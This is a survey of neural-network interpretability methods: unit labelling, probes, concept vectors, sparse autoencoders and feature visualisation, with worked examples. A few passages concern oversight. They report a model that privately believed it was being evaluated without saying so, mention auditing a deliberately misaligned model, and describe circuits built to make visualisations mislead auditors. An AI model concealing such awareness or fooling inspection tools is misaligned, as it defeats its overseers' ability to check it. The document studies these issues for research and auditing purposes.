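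Among the architectures Zhou and colleagues compared, ResNet had the most concepts in its last convolutional layer, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. But VGG had the most concepts relative to its number of units, so part of ResNet's lead comes from its wider layer. Networks trained on scenes had more detectors than networks trained on single objects, perhaps because recognising a scene involves recognising several objects. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors.

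Bau and colleagues removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and widened its last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units. Accuracy hardly changed, but the wider layer had detectors for many more concepts. Widening it further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts. This suggests that a narrow layer can limit the number of detectable concepts, although the researchers called the experiment preliminary, and removing the fully connected layers may also have had an effect.

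### Rotating the axes

Bau and colleagues tested whether detectors appear simply because almost any direction in a layer matches some concept. They rotated the activations of AlexNet's 256 last-layer units at random, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of all the old ones. The number of concepts with detectors fell by 80%, and it fell by less when the rotation was smaller.

As in the toy model, a rotation discards no information. Suppose one unit has activation a for dogs and another has activation b for cars. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2. Both values respond to dogs and to cars, but a later layer can recover a as (u + v)/√2. The rotated network can therefore give exactly the same answers as the original. Zhou and colleagues also retrained the later layers of a similar network from scratch and reached 51.9% accuracy with the original activations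 and 51.7% with rotated ones.

The result is good evidence that training aligns recognisable concepts with individual units in these networks. It also shows that a network with few detectors may still represent the same concepts along other directions, where Network Dissection cannot find them. Bau and colleagues suspected that this explains why batch normalisation, a technique that rescales activations during training, sharply reduced the number of detectors while slightly raising accuracy.

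### Linear probes and their controls

A linear probe reads a whole layer at once, so rotating the layer makes no difference to what it can find. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached one to each of many layers in trained image classifiers. The network's weights stay fixed while the probe learns weights W and constants b for the prediction

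p = softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the layer's activation vector and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the classifier ResNet-50, the error in predicting the image's class fell from 99% for a probe on the raw pixels to 31% for one near the end.

Later layers put the information in the pixels into a form that a simple classifier, or probe, can use, but they cannot add information about the image. Even untrained layers can help. In a small network for handwritten digits, random weights alone cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A successful probe therefore does not prove that training taught the network anything about the concept.

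Control tasks test whether a probe's accuracy comes from what the probe itself learns, for example by memorising that "walk" is usually a verb, rather than from the network's representations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising them word by word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

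A linear probe on ELMo, an early language model, scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Cutting that hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on real parts of speech. The random-tag control also affected comparisons between layers, because ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second but lower selectivity.

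The control also has weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve the task for every word in the training set. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags drops substantially when a randomly initialised model replaces the trained one, so the score depends on the network as well as the probe. Researchers still use the method, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

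High selectivity suggests that the probe relied on more than memorisation, but the network may not use the information the probe finds. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences. Tense could not help with this task, yet probes for tense were 78–83% accurate, compared with 80–83% for models trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. When models trained on ordinary data started with random word vectors instead, the probes were only 60–63% accurate.

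In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed a property from the final layer of the language model BERT to test directly whether the model uses it. They trained a linear probe for the property, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this until new linear probes did no better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

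| Property | Accuracy of the probe | BERT's word accuracy before removal | After removal | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |

The two probes were about equally accurate, but only the part of speech mattered for the output. The random control shows that much of the damage came from deleting 585 directions of any kind. In this test, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%. Elazar and colleagues note that BERT might use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but no longer in the last.

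### Concept activation vectors

Researchers can also use a probe's direction to test whether a concept affects a particular answer. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) called their version Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The user supplies examples of the concept, such as pictures of striped objects, and a linear classifier learns to distinguish the network's activations on these examples from its activations on random pictures. The concept activation vector v is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing toward the striped examples.

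The next step measures how the network's score for a class, such as "zebra", changes when the activations move slightly in that direction. This is the directional derivative

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the layer's activation vector for image x and h is the class score computed from it. The gradient ∇h lists how fast the score rises with each activation. If it is (2, −1) for one zebra picture and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and moving toward "striped" raises the zebra score. For another picture with a gradient of (1, −1), S = −0.2. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive, so 80 out of 100 gives 0.8.

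Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues retrained the classifier, typically 500 times, with different random pictures for comparison. They kept a concept only if a statistical test showed that its average score differed from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "striped" passed this test for zebras, but "dotted" failed despite its high score.

Kim and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with captions written into them, where some captions were wrong. They then removed the captions to see how much each network relied on the picture itself. TCAV scores for the picture and the caption closely followed this measure, which is encouraging, but the test covered few classes.

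TCAV comes closer than an ordinary probe to showing that a network uses a concept, but its score counts only the sign of S, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every picture scores 1. The score also covers only very small steps along the concept vector. A larger step in the same direction can have a completely different effect, as with Hewitt's steering vector, which leads a language model to different tasks at different strengths. The vector also depends on the example pictures used to define the concept. When pictures of stripes were ranked using a vector for "CEO", pinstripes came highest, probably because of the suits and ties in the CEO pictures.

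### Automatic labels and better scores

Labelling pixels by hand is slow and restricts the choice of concepts. In 2020, Bau and colleagues replaced the hand-made labels with predictions from an image segmentation network, which extended the list to 1,825 concepts. Vision-language models, trained on images with matching text, extend it much further because they can estimate how well almost any phrase fits an image. To label a unit, a program can score every image against thousands of phrases and choose the phrase whose scores best follow the unit's activations. Other methods have a model describe the unit in its own words, based on the inputs that activate it most. To test the description, a second model can predict the unit's activations from it, or an image generator can produce new test pictures.

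Automatic labels are only as reliable as the score used to select or check them. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 such scores and illustrated the problem with a unit that responds to pets. The unit is active on two pictures of dogs and one of a cat, but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo.

| Label | Share of active pictures that fit the label | Share of the label's pictures that activate the unit | IoU |
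|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose a unit is active on all pictures of pets and no others. Researchers often ask people to check a label by looking only at the pictures that activate the unit, but this cannot distinguish "pet" from "animal", because those pictures all fit both labels. Checking only the pictures that have the label cannot distinguish "pet" from "dog", because the unit is active on every picture of either. Intersection over union (IoU) is highest for "pet", the correct label.

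Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two general tests. They took a correct set of labels and either deleted half of them at random or doubled their number by labelling random inputs. A sound score should fall in both cases. Only five of the 18 scores passed reliably, among them IoU and the ordinary correlation between labels and activations. Correlation failed when half the sample was strongly activating inputs and the rest was random, a design that researchers often use for language models. With that design, doubling the labels lowered the score for only 60% of units, compared with nearly 100% under uniform sampling.

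For units whose function was already known, correlation ranked correct labels above wrong ones more reliably than IoU did. One likely reason is that IoU uses only whether each activation is above or below a threshold.

### How the cut-off and the word list shape the result

The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient in some cases and too strict in others. If a unit's highlighted pixels and a concept's labelled pixels both number 50,000, an overlap of about 3,850 pixels is enough to pass. That is about 15 times the overlap expected by chance, but 92% of the highlighted pixels lie outside the concept. If sky covers 2 million of the 10 million pixels, a unit whose 50,000 highlighted pixels are all sky fails, because its IoU is only 50,000/2,000,000 = 0.025. With 0.5% of pixels highlighted, no concept that covers more than 12.5% of all pixels can reach 0.04.

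Unit 150, the airplane detector in VGG-16, had an IoU of only 0.09, while the best bus and airplane units in ResNet and DenseNet exceeded 0.25. Bau and colleagues found that changing the IoU cut-off altered the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. Comparisons between networks are therefore more trustworthy than claims about the share of recognisable units, provided the networks are scored with the same settings. These include the cut-off, which Frankle and Bau set at 0.05 in their study of pruned networks.

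The word list affects the results just as much. People described one AlexNet unit as a window detector, but Network Dissection labelled it "chequered". A unit that detects Cammarata's V shapes would get a poor score or a misleading name if "V shape" were not on the list.

A longer list does not remove the problem. For example, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) used their tool *ConceptTracer* to analyse TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, with hospital records as the data and diagnostic codes as the concepts. They measured how strongly each unit was associated with each diagnosis, and what share this made up of the unit's total association with all listed diagnoses. A unit equally associated with every diagnosis would have a share of 4.2% on their list of 24 broad diagnoses and 0.3% on their list of 354 narrow ones. After correcting for chance by shuffling the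 labels, they found that fewer than 1% of units had a significant link to a specific concept. This strict statistical test is not comparable with an IoU cut-off, so the low figure doesn't show that TabPFN is less interpretable than an image classifier.

Removal experiments have found a connection between a unit's overlap with a concept and its effect on the network's answers, although overlap alone does not show that a unit has an effect. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes a unit whose removal lowered accuracy by 0.2 points over 365 scene classes, but by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. In VGG-16, the units that mattered to many scene classes tended to have higher IoU scores than those that mattered to one or none.

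A high score does not necessarily mean that people can understand the unit. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) criticise Network Dissection for treating agreement with a labelled concept as if it were interpretability. A unit can pass the cut-off for "dog" even if most of its highlighted pixels would puzzle a viewer, and a unit with an obvious pattern can fail because nobody labelled that pattern. Colin and colleagues instead asked people to predict where a feature would respond in a new image and to describe the feature in their own words.

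## Extracting features from trained networks with sparse autoencoders

Network Dissection, probes and concept activation vectors can only find concepts that somebody chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns a long list of directions from a layer's activations without labels, and people or language models name the directions afterwards. SAEs have been among the most popular tools for studying language models since 2023, but researchers now dispute how much the early successes proved.

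### Encoder, sparsity rule and decoder

An SAE receives the activation vector x of one layer and tries to output the same vector. In between, it has to describe x with only a few entries from its list:

z = Ex + b

a = Act(z)

x′ = Da + c

The encoder E is a table of weights that gives every entry a score, z. The sparsity rule Act sets most scores to zero, and the remaining numbers, a, are the strengths of the active entries. The decoder D holds one direction for each entry. It multiplies each direction by the entry's strength and adds up the results. The constants b and c are also learned. Researchers call the entries features, but they disagree about whether the original network represents each of them.

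Zhang and colleagues describe two common sparsity rules. An SAE with an L1 penalty sets negative scores to zero, and training minimises

L = |x − x′|² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ)

where m is the length of the list and λ sets the price of activity relative to reconstruction error. A TopK SAE keeps the k highest scores, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty.

Suppose a layer has two units and the list contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the last of which stood for "French" in an earlier example. The activation vector (3, 4) can be written exactly as either 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) or 5 × (0.6, 0.8). The L1 penalty is 7λ for the description with two directions and 5λ for French alone, so training favours French. A TopK SAE with k = 1 could use only one direction.

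The L1 penalty makes an SAE understate how strongly features are present. With λ = 0.4, giving the French feature its true strength of 5 gives a loss of 0 + 2.00 = 2.00, while a strength of 4.8 gives a lower loss of 0.04 + 1.92 = 1.96. TopK avoids this, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it can exclude a feature with a positive score because k others score higher. A "dog" feature might therefore be inactive on a photograph of a dog in a crowded street. Newer designs let the number of active features vary between inputs. BatchTopK selects the highest scores across a whole batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns the threshold above which a feature counts as active.

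### A longer description of the same network

An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input through a narrow middle layer. An SAE has a middle layer much wider than the layer it describes (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026, *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*). *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a standard size of 32 features per dimension of the layer. For a layer of 2,304 dimensions in the language model Gemma-2-2B, this gave a dictionary of 73,728 features, of which between 80 and 320 were active at a time, depending on the setting.

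The encoder and decoder for that single layer contain 2 × 2,304 × 73,728 weights, or about 340 million. Covering all 26 layers would take about 8.8 billion, several times as many as the model has. Each token's description becomes shorter, since a few hundred active features replace 2,304 numbers, but reading it requires a dictionary far larger than the network it describes. If superposition lets a layer store more features than it has dimensions, some expansion of this kind is unavoidable. Building an SAE leaves the original network unchanged, so it doesn't reduce its accuracy, but it doesn't make the network smaller or faster either.

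### The first nameable features

The idea is older than language models. According to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025), neuroscientists showed in the 1990s that sparse coding, which represents each of many possible signals with a few active cells, could explain what simple cells in the visual cortex respond to. In 2023, studies of small transformers, including one by Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find features for DNA sequences and legal terminology.

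A year later Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model. As Ronge and colleagues recount, the largest dictionary had about 34 million features, including ones for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in computer code and sycophantic praise. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages, and in both images and text. Anthropic also changed the model's answers by fixing features at unusually high values. When it set a feature for transit infrastructure to five times its normal maximum, the model's advice on reaching a nearby grocery store changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge". The researchers believed that a complete set of features would be orders of magnitude larger than 34 million. Bricken and colleagues had also warned that a feature's weaker activations might have other meanings.

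Millions of features are too many for people to describe by hand, so language models write and test the descriptions, as they do for single units. The original score is the correlation between the feature's real activations and those a model predicts from the description. Another test, called fuzzing, takes less compute. Tokens are highlighted in several passages, and a model uses the description to identify the passages where the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

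Researchers have since added other measures. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Sparse probing measures how closely individual features follow known concepts such as sentiment, and causal editing tests whether changing features produces targeted changes in the model's behaviour. In experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, fully trained SAEs scored 0.85 for explained variance, 0.90 for automatic interpretability, and 0.72 for both sparse probing and causal editing, out of a maximum of 1. Taken alone, an interpretability score of 0.90 suggests that most SAE features have a meaning that a short description can capture.

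### How well random features score

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs in which an essential part stayed random. In one version, the decoder had fixed random directions, and the encoder learned when to use them. In another, the encoder's weights were random and fixed, so training could adjust only the decoder and the activation thresholds. A third, less strict version let each decoder direction move only within about 37 degrees of its random starting point (a cosine of at least 0.8).

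| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These baselines are only partly random. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that point. This is a substantial match, since two random directions in a layer of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. When the decoder is frozen, the encoder still learns when each feature is active, and the automatic descriptions depend only on that. The experiment therefore shows that good scores on these four measures cannot establish that an SAE has found the network's own features, but it doesn't show that trained SAE features are arbitrary.

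Heap and colleagues randomised the network instead of the SAE, training TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. They used a larger language model to describe 100 features from each SAE and perform the fuzzing test. The scores for trained and random networks were similar in many settings, especially in the larger models, even though a network with random weights has learned nothing about language.

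The structure may come from the text, which is one explanation Heap and colleagues consider. Even a random network usually gives the token "Paris" the same starting vector each time. If later layers preserve that vector well enough, an SAE can find a feature for "Paris", and a language model can easily describe the feature. As a control, they gave every token a new random vector at each occurrence, and the descriptions then did little better than chance.

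The SAEs did differ in a way that the fuzzing score did not detect. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature active on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features there stand for more abstract properties. In random networks, it tended to be lower, and the features did not become more complex with depth. Entropy is a crude measure of abstraction, since a feature active on unrelated tokens would also score highly, but the result suggests that SAEs capture some of what training adds.

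Earlier comparisons with random networks were more favourable to SAEs. Bricken and colleagues found that automatic scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues also saw a wider gap in their smallest models than in their largest. Another study found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that text makes a random network look better than chess does because words and the concepts they express are both rare, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. As with Hewitt and Liang's random tags for probes, a score means little until researchers know what it would be if the network had learned nothing relevant.

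### Recovering features that are known to exist

Nobody has a correct list of a real network's features to check an SAE against. Korznikov and colleagues therefore generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions present in each example. They gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active features, neither of which is known for a real network.

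When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (another recent design) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none. BatchTopK learned directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only 3 of the 3,200 features. In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared about once in 16 examples and the rarest about once in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common.

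The success of TopK in the easier case shows that the activations contained the necessary information and that the other designs failed because of how they were trained. The loss of rare features is harder to dismiss. A rare feature contributes to the reconstruction error on far fewer examples than a common one, so giving it a dictionary entry does little to reduce the total error. Someone using an SAE to search for an unusual behaviour would need those entries.

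Even an SAE with the correct directions can identify the wrong features in an input. In the pentagon described earlier, features 1 and 3, each with strength 1, together produce the same activations as feature 2 alone with strength 0.618. The L1 penalty is 2λ for the true description and 0.618λ for the false one, so it favours the false one. A wider layer has more room to give different combinations distinct activations, but the sparsest description of an input is still not always the true one.

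### Different features from different random seeds

The list of features also depends on chance. Squires and Ravikumar point out that training the same SAE on the same data with a different random seed, which sets the starting weights, can produce very different features. A researcher trying to turn down a concept would then change the network's activations in different ways depending on which SAE they had trained. Two different lists could not both be the one correct description of the network, even if every feature on them could be named.

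The uniqueness results for dictionary learning described earlier don't rule this out, because they don't guarantee that training will find the unique answer. Korznikov and colleagues found that the training error of their SAEs soon stopped falling, while the decoder's directions remained near their random starting points. They suspect that small adjustments to random directions are enough to reconstruct the activations well. If so, this could explain why different starting points lead to different dictionaries.

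### Labels with hidden exceptions

The sparsity penalty itself causes some faults, such as feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of the role of a general one. Suppose "animal" and "tiger" are directions at right angles, and both have a strength of 1 when a text mentions a tiger. Using two features gives an L1 penalty of 2λ. If the tiger feature takes on the combined direction, it can describe the same activations alone with a strength of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. The animal feature then doesn't activate on tigers, although people would still label it "animal" based on its strongest examples.

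Adding features to an SAE does not always help it isolate a concept. Zhang and colleagues' geometric condition implies that an SAE with an L1 penalty cannot isolate tigers, however many features it has, if the activations of some other animals lie among those of tigers. They expect this problem especially in hierarchies, where a specific concept has to be separated from the rest of a broader one.

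Ronge and colleagues tested feature labels and steering with publicly available SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. An automatic label depends only on the text that activates a feature, not on how the feature affects the model's output. They therefore used a stricter definition, under which a feature matches a human concept if it responds reliably to the concept and changing the feature changes the concept's role in the output. They reproduced Anthropic's basic results, but the effect of steering varied with the layer, strength and context, and features with related themes were hard to tell apart. The coffee feature in their paper's title is also active on "coffins", an unrelated word that starts with the same four letters.

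One odd activation doesn't show how common such errors are. The researchers also had no access to Claude 3 Sonnet and had to assume that Llama's features behave similarly. Still, the example illustrates why a feature's strongest activations aren't enough to justify a label. Gurnee and colleagues had already found this with the unit that seemed to detect paper titles. Anthropic's researchers suggested in 2024 that automatic labels should count only as hypotheses.

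### What the reconstruction leaves out

Replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction shows how much the network's predictions depend on what the SAE misses. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually made a language model no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying how features in different layers interact would require inserting several SAEs at once, which could make the model perform even worse.

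Papers often compare this loss with the damage from setting the whole layer to zero, which makes it look small. Suppose a model's prediction error is 2 nats, rising to 2.5 with the SAE's reconstruction and to 12 with zeros. The extra 0.5 nats raises perplexity by 65%, yet the SAE is said to "recover" 95% of the loss because zeroing the layer adds 10 nats. Bushnaq adds that the same increase is much worse for a good model than for a poor one, because a good model needs far more training to reduce its error by that amount.

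In replies, the researcher Leo Gao agreed that this common measure gives misleadingly large numbers, but proposed also judging SAEs by whether people can explain when each feature is active. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thought the conversion into computing power was hard to do well and that SAEs could be useful despite their errors. Bushnaq's estimate is for SAEs from 2024, and newer ones may lose less.

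### Whether the dictionary is worth building

The strongest practical reason to use an SAE is that it can reveal something nobody thought to look for. Researchers who already know what they want to detect and have labelled examples can train a probe, which takes far fewer resources. Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 in which SAEs performed poorly on practical tasks or generalised badly. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also published negative results for SAEs. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team said it had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to problems on which it could measure practical progress.

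SAEs can also be compared with a network's single units, which need neither labels nor a dictionary. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected units by looking at what activates them and what they add to the output. These units generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training. An SAE is therefore worth training only if it outperforms both the network's own units and a random dictionary.

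Cammarata, and Tigges and colleagues, go further and argue that SAEs lead researchers to study an approximation of the network when they could study the network itself. Besides running the detection test described earlier, Tigges and colleagues removed a unit and replaced its activity with a simulation based only on its written description. The simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage. This test is more demanding than fuzzing because the description must preserve the unit's effect on the model's predictions. However, it covered only strong activations, and it provides little evidence about the residual stream, where single units have no special status and researchers most often use SAEs.

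Researchers still use SAEs. Heap and colleagues consider the standard scores useful but insufficient, and recommend routine comparisons with random networks rather than abandoning the method. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers in the company's fellowship programme called SAEs a valuable tool and presented a new variant.

### Explanations in ordinary language

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents another autoencoder from Anthropic, which describes activations in sentences. It starts as two copies of the language model being studied. One copy turns an activation vector into text, and the other turns the text back into a vector. Training rewards both when the reconstructed vector is close to the original. The text replaces the SAE's list of active features, and nobody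 has to label it afterwards.

The method became part of the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where its explanations revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not mention this in its output. In a separate benchmark, automated auditors were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model when they used the method. Training does not directly reward explanations for being understandable or true, so an explanation could help reconstruct the activations and still mislead a reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods.

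The main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team had been to understand networks completely by breaking them down into interpretable components, and its SAEs came from that work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the year to December 2026 the team shifted toward research likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason for the shift is that a model's written reasoning may reveal less than it used to. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor activations directly.

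## Whether feature visualisations show what a unit responds to

Most of the labels discussed so far depend on a collection of existing inputs, and a unit may respond to something the collection lacks. Feature visualisation instead generates an image that makes a chosen unit or direction respond strongly. The technique dates from 2009. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert introduced what became the standard version and used it to show how features develop from layer to layer in GoogLeNet, the image classifier also known as Inception v1.

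### From noise to a picture

The usual procedure, activation maximisation, keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the image. It starts from random noise and repeats the following step, 1,000 times in the version by Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*:

x ← x + η ∂f/∂x

Here x is the image, f(x) is the unit's activation and η is the step size. The gradient ∂f/∂x lists how fast the activation rises with each pixel. Suppose an image has two pixels and the unit computes f = 2x₁ − x₂, so the gradient is (2, −1). From the image (0.5, 0.5), a step with η = 0.1 gives (0.7, 0.4), and the activation rises from 0.5 to 1. In a real network the gradient depends on the image, so the program recalculates it at every step. The program may stop at a local peak instead of the highest one.

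Optimising raw pixels usually produces an image that looks like noise. Following the gradient often introduces abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, whereas the changes in photographs are mostly gradual. The same sensitivity to fine patterns makes adversarial examples possible, in which a barely visible change to an image causes a network to misclassify it.

One remedy is to subtract a penalty R(x), called a regulariser, for images that look unnatural:

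x* = argmax [f(x) − λR(x)]

The penalty might be high for extreme pixel values or for large differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets its weight. Another remedy is to shift, rescale or rotate the image at random before each step, which removes the advantage of patterns that work only at exact pixel positions. Researchers can also describe the image as a sum of waves and adjust those instead of the pixels. MACO, a method from 2023, fixes the strength of each wave at a value typical of natural images and adjusts only its phase, which determines where the wave's peaks fall.

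These techniques also work for features that involve many units. *SALVE* (2025) combines penalties and random transformations to visualise sparse autoencoder features, and *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to visualise the group of units behind a classifier's decision.

### How the method shapes the picture

The regulariser makes the picture depend on the researcher's choices as well as on the unit. Suppose a pattern of fine stripes gives a unit an activation of 10 and has a penalty of 8, while a smooth blob gives 8 and has a penalty of 2. With λ = 0.1, the stripes score 9.2 and the blob 7.8, so the picture shows stripes. With λ = 0.5, the stripes score 6 and the blob 7, so it shows a blob. Only the first picture suggests that the unit detects stripes, although the unit is the same.

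*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) expresses this in terms of probability. Maximising f(x) − λR(x) is the same as finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(f(x)) × exp(−λR(x)). The second factor is the researcher's assumption about which images are likely, not something taken from the network.

They also point out that the most probable image can be very atypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, although a typical sequence has about 600 heads. Similarly, the image that activates a unit most strongly may look unlike anything that normally activates it.

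In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) stopped at 6, 32 or 512 steps for one set of pictures, depending on what looked best. They noted that the field has no principled way to choose the number of steps.

### Networks built to mislead

Geirhos and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how far such pictures can be trusted. They call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test images. They showed this is possible by adding a small circuit to Inception v1. One unit in the circuit, unit A, responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut.

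The circuit uses an existing feather unit with activation F, an existing doughnut unit with activation D, and an added classifier. The classifier's output E is 1 for photographs and 0 for images produced during visualisation. Three more units combine these values:

B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F + kE − k)

A = B + C

The constant k is larger than any activation, for example 100. If a photograph of feathers gives F = 20, D = 1 and E = 1, then B = 0 and C = 20, so A = 20. During visualisation E = 0, so C = 0 and A = D. The gradient then comes entirely from the doughnut unit.

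Geirhos and colleagues added such a circuit to every unit in the last layer, which let them swap the units' visualisations or replace them with a chosen image, such as the *Mona Lisa*. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the classifier misclassified about 0.5% of its inputs.

Their other method needs no classifier. In ResNet-50, visualisations produced much higher activations than photographs did, so the researchers gave a middle layer extra components that stay inactive at the levels photographs produce but take over at higher ones. All 512 units in the layer then had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy did not change. Both methods also worked on a network trained to resist adversarial examples.

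Few developers have a reason to do this, but the result matters if a regulator uses visualisations to audit a company's model. An auditor could find the extra components by inspecting the architecture. However, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) showed in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* that visualisations can be altered without changing the architecture, including in vision transformers. Even then, the natural images that activate a feature most still largely reveal what it responds to.

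### How an ordinary network processes the pictures

Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified Inception v1. They visualised units in the last layer, where each unit stands for a known class, and fed the resulting images back into the network. If the visualisation of the "cat" unit explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

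They measured this with the rank correlation between two images' activations in each layer. They then rescaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. For example, if these two correlations were 0.5 and 0.3, a correlation of 0.32 between visualisations and photographs of the same class would score 0.1.

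In the first two thirds of the network, the score was close to 0, meaning that a visualisation of a class resembled photographs of that class about as much as photographs of unrelated classes did. The score rose in the last third, as expected for pictures designed to activate a unit at the end of the network. Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the low scores, because photographs from a collection with none of the network's classes were still more similar to photographs of their own class than to photographs of other classes, except in the last few layers.

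The test covered one network and ten classes. A visualisation that repeats cat eyes and fur across the whole image might score poorly even if the unit does respond to eyes and fur, although it would still be a poor account of how the network processes a photograph of one cat. Passing the test would not prove reliability either. If a unit responds to grass, a visualisation showing a realistic cow on grass could pass while suggesting the wrong concept.

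### What a maximum reveals about a function

In the same paper, Geirhos and colleagues prove that visualisation cannot be reliable in general. Suppose someone knows the images that produce a unit's highest and lowest activations, and both values, and wants to predict the activation on a new image. Guessing the midpoint is never wrong by more than half the range. For many kinds of function, including neural networks, no method can guarantee a smaller error.

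An image with a single pixel, whose brightness x lies between 0 and 1, shows why. One unit's activation is 0 up to x = 0.5, then rises steadily to 1 at x = 1. Another unit's activation rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, then stays at 1. Both activations are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so a visualisation can show the same two images for both units. But at x = 0.5 one activation is 0 and the other is 1, so any single prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the units.

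| Assumption about the unit | Can its extremes guarantee a useful prediction? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| It belongs to a neural network, even a trained one | No |
| It consists of linear pieces | No |
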